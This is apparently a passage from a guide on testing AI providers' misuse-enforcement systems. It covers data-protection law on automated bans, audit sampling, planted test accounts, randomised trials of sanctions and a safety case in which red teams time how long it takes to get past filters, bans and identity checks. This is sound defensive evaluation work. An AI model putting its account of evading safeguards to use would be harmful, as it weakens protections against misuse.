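Data protection law applies whether or not a chat is public. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

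An hour of throttling probably does not affect a hobbyist significantly enough for the right to apply, but an automatic ban might meet that threshold for a freelancer who needs the account to earn a living. The right belongs to individuals, so a company such as Belo could not rely on it for its corporate account.

The rule still applies when a person approves whatever the software proposes. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud, and found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. A reviewer needs the time, evidence and authority to reject a flag, which someone who approves 300 bans an hour lacks in practice.

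A provider may be responsible even when another company imposes the penalty. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. By analogy, if a deployer automatically bans everyone its provider flags, the provider's flag might count as the decision. No court seems to have applied this reasoning to an AI provider.

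In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how an automated decision used their data. If the company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. This resembles the independent review suggested above for secret evidence. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a company designing an enforcement ladder should check the current text.

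Britain has comparable rules. Its Online Safety Act requires the services it covers to take complaints from users they have warned, suspended or banned over content the services consider illegal. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives companies more freedom to automate important decisions, but people can still contest those decisions and ask for a human to intervene. OpenAI directs British users to its general appeals process and aims to review appeals promptly, though complex cases may take longer. OpenAI's page *The Australian Online Safety Act* directs Australians to the same process, including when OpenAI's own detection tools prompted the penalty. Neither the British nor the Australian page sets a deadline, so users who need their account for work cannot tell whether to wait or look for another tool.

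## Testing whether the ladder works

Suppose the coding company bans 100 users in March and 200 in April. Misuse may have doubled, the detector may have improved, a manager may have tightened the rules, or reviewers may have banned more innocent people. The count would be the same in each case. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) describes this problem in the removal counts that social media companies publish, and it applies equally to Anthropic's ban totals.

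Accuracy is a nearly useless measure when misuse is rare, though the Digital Services Act requires companies to report on it for their automated tools. The coding company's detector classifies 99.5% of the million users correctly. But only 500 of them are misusers, so a detector that never flagged anyone would classify 99.95% correctly.

Wei and colleagues built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. It was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. They argue that companies should report both precision and recall, the share of real violations that the system catches.

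### Six useful measures

To judge the whole ladder, a company has to know the detector's precision and recall, how much harm people do before a sanction, and what they do after it.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Re-offence rate by rung | Share of users sanctioned at that rung who commit another confirmed violation within 90 days | People who leave, or return under another name, look reformed |
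| Time to an effective stop | Days from the first violation to the last harmful answer, through any account | The company may not know about the first violation or the other accounts |
| Precision by rung | Share of sanctions that an auditor confirms | The auditor may repeat the reviewer's mistake |
| Harm before action | Harmful answers given, or victims found, before the stop | Someone has to judge how serious each one was |
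| Returns after bans | Share of banned users whom the company finds again within 90 days | Poor detection makes the figure look good |
| Legitimate users lost | Share of wrongly sanctioned users who leave, minus the share of similar unsanctioned users who leave | The company knows only the mistakes it has found |

Suppose a company suspends 200 users. Over the next 90 days, 28 of them offend again and 60 never come back. The re-offence rate is 14% of everyone suspended, but 20% of the 140 who returned. A company that publishes only the lower rate is treating the 60 who left as reformed, when they may have moved to a competitor. It should therefore publish how many users it suspended, how many re-offended and how many never came back.

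The time to an effective stop is often longer than the time to a ban. If the company bans someone after three days but takes another month to find their second account, the effective stop took more than 30 days. The average can also hide the worst cases, so the company should look at the slowest tenth of cases separately.

### Wrongful sanctions that nobody reports

The company can look for mistakes that nobody appeals by having an auditor who took no part in the original decisions review a random sample of sanctioned accounts. If the company mixes in some accounts it never sanctioned and hides which are which, the auditor can't simply agree with colleagues.

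If an auditor finds 20 mistakes in a sample of 200 suspensions, the estimated error rate is 10%, and the true rate probably lies between 6% and 14%. Each rung needs its own sample because warnings vastly outnumber bans, so a single sample of all sanctions would contain hardly any bans.

A case from October 2026 suggests what such an audit could find. According to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher, known online as log4j, for "cyber abuse", two days after he published his work on a Samsung television. He said he had only been reverse engineering his own devices. He lost access to about $500 of credit. After 11 days OpenAI restored the account and apologised for an incorrect deactivation.

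Before OpenAI restored the account, a researcher at the company who posts as roon wrote that it had never prohibited reverse engineering with its coding tool, that such blocks were mostly accidental, and that it was fixing the problem. The banned man was well known and many people had taken up his case, but less prominent users may have lost their accounts for the same reason without anyone noticing. An audit of bans for cyber abuse could find them, and might have exposed the error before it became a public dispute.

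### Misuse that nobody flags

The company's detector misses 50 misusers a month among the roughly 994,500 accounts it does not flag. Reviewers checking those accounts at random would have to read about 20,000, on average, to find one misuser. At ten minutes per account, that would take about 3,300 hours.

In reality the company would not know that there were 50. It can estimate the number without reading everything by using weighted sampling, which selects suspicious-looking accounts more often and then corrects for that in the estimate.

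Suppose 14,500 of the unflagged accounts have scores just below the detector's threshold, and 35 of the missed misusers are among them. Reviewers read one in five of these accounts, 2,900 in all, and find about seven misusers. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 35. The review takes about 480 hours, or four months for one reviewer.

The remaining 980,000 accounts look harmless but include 15 misusers. If reviewers check one in a thousand at random, or 980 accounts, they will almost certainly find none of them. By the rule of three, when *n* random checks turn up no cases, the true rate is probably below about 3 ÷ *n*. After 980 such checks, the company can conclude only that the group probably has fewer than about 3,000 misusers, which is very weak assurance.

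The rule comes from working out how high the rate of misuse could be before finding no misusers would be surprising. If a share *p* of accounts are misusers, the chance of finding none in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *p* is about 3.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted sampling system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system favours items that many people saw and items that a safety model rates as risky. Every item keeps some chance of selection, and the calculation divides each result by that chance. For the same number of labels, the share of violations in Pinterest's samples was 6 to 11 times as high as with weighting by views alone.

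Weighting too heavily by risk can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate weighting narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but extreme weighting made it 2.9 times wider than moderate weighting did. The coding company has the same problem on a small scale. If its reviewers found one misuser among the 980 harmless-looking accounts, that account would count as a thousand, and the estimate would jump from 35 to 1,035.

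Pinterest measures prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Facebook (2019) chose the same measure because it includes violations that nobody detects or reports. An AI conversation usually has only one viewer, so an AI company would do better to measure how many harmful answers the model gives and how severe they are.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

Most of Pinterest's labels come from an AI model, which cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human review. But when violations are rare, a labeller's false positives can outnumber the real violations it finds, as they do among the coding company's flags, and make the estimate far too high.

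Suppose a model classifies all 994,500 unflagged accounts with a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Its positive results would include about 994 innocent users and at most 50 misusers, so a person should confirm every positive result before it is added to the estimate.

When violations are less rare, a formula can correct for the labeller's mistakes:

*True rate* = (*measured rate* − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

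Here *f* is the share of non-violating items the labeller wrongly flags, and *r* is the share of real violations it catches. If the measured rate is 0.2%, *f* is 0.1% and *r* is 90%, the true rate is about 0.11%. The correction is only as accurate as the company's estimate of *f*, which it has to keep checking against human decisions.

Switching to a new labeller can also create a false trend in measured misuse. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company has begun using AI to help measure violating content, and its next reports will reflect the change. A company that switches methods should run the old and new ones on the same sample for a while so that people can tell whether misuse changed or only the measurement did.

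Pinterest never uses its measurement labels to punish anyone. That is a good rule for an AI company too, with an exception for signs that someone is in serious danger.

Auditing unflagged accounts also intrudes on privacy in a way that Pinterest mostly avoids, because it means reading the private conversations of people whom nobody suspects. The coding company could have software read the sample first, remove names, and show human reviewers only the exchanges that look like misuse. The estimate would still leave out customers with zero data retention, and the company should say so when it publishes the figure.

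### Planted test accounts

A company can also test its ladder with staged misuse. Staff or contractors open accounts and follow a script, and the company records whether enforcement follows, at which rung and how soon. The reviewers should know that planted accounts exist but not which ones.

Some of the test accounts should simulate innocent users, such as a hired tester with written permission to probe a server, or a novelist whose villain is a hacker. The company can use these accounts to check whether innocent users can clear their names. For example, it can see whether the tester's proof of permission reaches a reviewer before the throttle turns into a suspension.

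If the ladder catches all of 300 planted misusers, the rule of three suggests it misses fewer than 1% of such people. But if the 300 accounts are small variations on ten scripts, the company has run something closer to ten tests, and ten successes are compatible with missing about a quarter. The result also applies only to the kinds of misuse the company thought of, and real attackers will try others.

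Test scripts should ask for harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, so that a failed safeguard doesn't release a working attack. A senior person outside the review team should hold a list of the test accounts, because reviewers could otherwise report a planted threat to the police.

### Finding out what caused a change

Suppose 80% of warned users break no rules in the next month. Some of them would have stopped without a warning. People also tend to receive warnings when their behavior is at its worst, and most would have calmed down on their own.

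*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) demonstrates the problem on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for debate. A simple comparison of users before and after moderators removed a comment found several changes in their behaviour. The study then used a second comparison, based on comments that some users posted after breaking a rule but before the removal. With that comparison, three of the apparent changes could no longer be credited to the removal.

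The best remedy is to randomly assign users who are due the same sanction to different versions of it, such as two wordings of a warning or a suspension of one day or three. With enough users, the groups will be similar in other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from the version they received. All users in one organisation should get the same version, because colleagues may tell each other about their sanctions.

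A trial can look like a success or a failure depending on which outcome it measures. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of warnings on Ahmia, a search engine for the dark web. When people searched for child sexual abuse material, Ahmia blocked the search and showed one of nine messages with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. On seven days of the 70-day campaign, Ahmia chose the message at random for each search.

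On those days, 12.2% of the neutral messages led to a click on a help link. All eight of the other messages had higher click rates, and the most effective one described the harm to children. Before the campaign, the rate had been 8.7%. Even the neutral message had a higher rate than that, probably because the researchers had also simplified the page, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of the wording.

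The new warnings worked when judged by clicks, but the study detected no change in how often people searched for the material. The best estimate was an 8% fall in the odds that a search was for banned material, with a margin that ran from a 25% fall to a 13% rise. The warnings may therefore have had a useful effect on searches that was too small for the study to detect. Ahmia does not track its users, so the researchers also couldn't tell whether someone who saw a warning searched again, though a company that uses safety identifiers could.

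Ó Ciardha and colleagues also describe earlier trials that used decoy websites, which seemed to offer illicit material but showed only what researchers chose. Visitors who saw a warning about police or tracing gave up more often than those who saw no warning. Messages that offered confidential help worked about as well. The police warnings may be less effective on the dark web, where users know that tracing is difficult.

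When random assignment isn't possible, a company can compare users just above and just below a threshold, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did with Facebook comments. This works only if nobody can adjust scores to move cases across the threshold. If the threshold is 90, and reviewers give a 91 to users they want to suspend and an 89 to users they feel sorry for, the two groups differ before anyone is suspended.

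A staged roll-out suits changes that affect whole teams or organisations, such as a new throttle. The company introduces the throttle to a randomly chosen tenth of its customers in the first month, another tenth in the second, and so on. Until the last group gets it, the company can compare customers who have the throttle with those still waiting. Misusers may respond by moving to accounts that don't have it yet, which raises misuse in the comparison group and makes the throttle look more effective than it is.

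### How many users a trial needs

Suppose 20% of users offend again after a one-day suspension, and the company wants to know whether a three-day suspension would bring this down to 16%. The usual formula for the number of users in each group is:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two re-offence rates. The 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't real and 20% risk of missing one that is. To detect a fall from 20% to 16%, the company would need about 1,450 users per group, or 2,900 in all. Detecting a fall from 20% to 18% would require about 6,000 per group.

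The coding company has only about 500 misusers at a time, so it can't run this trial in a reasonable period. It could still test its first warning, which goes to more than 5,000 flagged users a month. Most of them are innocent, so the re-offence rate would mean little, but the company could measure how many reply with an explanation or proof of permission. It will have to rely on any results that large providers publish about the effect of suspensions.

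With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect weekly changes as small as 5% to 6.5% in the amount of violating content.

The comparison should include everyone assigned to each group, even those who left. On Wikipedia, more editors left after longer blocks. If longer suspensions also drive away more of the casual offenders, persistent offenders will make up a larger share of those who return after three days than of those who return after one. Comparing only the people who return would then make the longer suspension look less effective than it is. The company should also choose the outcome and the end date in advance. If it checks every week and stops as soon as the results look good, it will often find an improvement that doesn't exist.

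### What a company should not randomise

A company can fairly randomise when it doesn't know which of two responses is better and its published rules allow both. Randomising between two polite warnings needs little debate. With suspensions, it is safer to treat the published penalty as the maximum and randomly shorten it for some people, so that nobody gets a harsher penalty for the sake of research. Everyone should have the same right to appeal. The Ahmia researchers got approval from an ethics committee even for a test of wording.

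Permanent bans are poorly suited to randomized trials because a banned user may lose years of work. Police referrals are even less suitable, since random assignment could send armed officers to an innocent person's home or leave a victim unprotected. A company also should not withhold crisis support from a random half of the users who need it, or give some users a dangerous answer to see what they do with it.

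Rare catastrophic misuse would be hard to study even with an ethics committee's approval. If only a handful of people a year try to make a biological weapon, there will never be enough of them to compare two groups. A period without attacks also proves little. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, three years without an attack are still compatible with an average of one attack a year. For such risks, a company has to test its safeguards with people who pretend to be attackers.

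### Testing the whole system against severe misuse

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and by whom.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people out altogether, and some keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are good enough, and have outsiders collect or check some of it.
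4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new ways round the safeguards.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and show the reasoning to outside reviewers.

An important first step in testing an enforcement ladder is to set a specific goal, such as "A person with no training and a few thousand dollars should not be able to get help writing ransomware within a month." A goal like "Stop cyberattacks" is too vague to test. The specific goal also allows for the possibility that the ladder won't stop a professional gang.

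*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies these steps to an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000. The developer temporarily suspends users before warning them, then bans them if the suspicious requests continue. A person reviews the worst cases and may report them to the authorities.

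The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to a disaster. It then pays a red team, people who play the attackers, to get useful answers to those requests. A curve then shows how many answers each member had obtained after a given number of hours. The developer keeps testing after release, for example by paying outsiders for weaknesses they find.

The developer tests bans separately, because constantly locking out the red team would leave it little time to look for other weaknesses. In the main test nobody loses an account, but a member who would have triggered a ban has hours added to their time. A second team sets the number of hours by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks and back onto the service. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods, which the team can't try.

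An invented example shows how bans can delay misuse. Suppose a novice needs 100 useful answers, and without safeguards he could collect and use them in 20 days. Getting past the filters takes half an hour per answer, which adds about six working days. The company also bans him ten times, and each ban delays him by three days, so the project now takes 56 days. If 40% of such people would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 56, the safeguards prevent three-quarters of the successes.

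The bans cause most of that delay, and the three days depend on strong identity checks. If he can buy a new account in an hour, the ten bans add little more than a day and the whole project takes about 27 days. A company that sells access to anyone with an email address would overstate the delay if it used the higher figure.

Clymer and colleagues turn the delay into an estimate of yearly harm:

*Risk* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

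Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries. Safeguards lower this average by making any given chance of success take longer to reach. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without its model, and releases the model only if the remainder is below a limit set in advance.

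If the estimate later rises towards the limit, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, a technique that defeated every safeguard took three months to push the risk over the limit, so a one-month deadline left enough time. But that deadline is arbitrary, and the three-month result depends on the values chosen for the simulation.

The method has serious limits, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge several. It works poorly when a few answers are enough to cause great harm, or when an attacker needs only days. They call their model a toy and its numbers highly uncertain. The model also treats every attempt as independent, which seems doubtful when attackers can buy accounts from the same reseller and share any technique that works.

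Even so, the developer has to write down a number for how much it expects a ban to achieve, which others can then dispute. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as one of several paths, another being to show that the model can't give dangerous help in the first place.

Most published tests leave out much of the enforcement ladder. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research group GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. Current evaluations mainly examine the model and its filters, and do not fully cover access controls or monitoring after release. The report recommends publishing false positive rates and separate results for each way a company offers a model. Separate results would suit a provider such as Anthropic, which applies different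 safeguards to ordinary and vetted users of the same model.

### Signs that a ladder is failing

Some failures show up in routine records long before a trial or an audit is finished. If 40 users win appeals in a month and 30 of them were reverse engineering their own devices, a rule is wrong, even if successful appeals are rare overall. The company should therefore sort successful appeals by cause and look for clusters.

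Reviewers who confirm every flag are another warning sign. In the worked example, about 21% of second flags are real misuse, and a careful reviewer who makes a few mistakes would confirm about 23% of the queue. Someone who confirms 95% is probably not reading the conversations. The company can check by adding cases it knows are innocent to the queue, but it should look at the workload before blaming the reviewer.

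Teams sometimes set their thresholds by how many cases their staff can handle. A short-handed team that raises its thresholds to open fewer cases should record the change and estimate how much misuse now gets through. Otherwise, a manager who sees only a shorter queue and fewer confirmed violations may conclude that misuse has fallen and that the team needs even fewer people.

Misuse can also move to where the company isn't watching. If violations fall in the chat product while unusual traffic rises through the API, the same people may have changed channels, as French file-sharers did. The company can check by comparing all its products over the same weeks and tracing known groups across them. It won't see people who have left for another provider or an open model, so it also has to ask other companies and the investigators who deal with victims whether the same scams continue.
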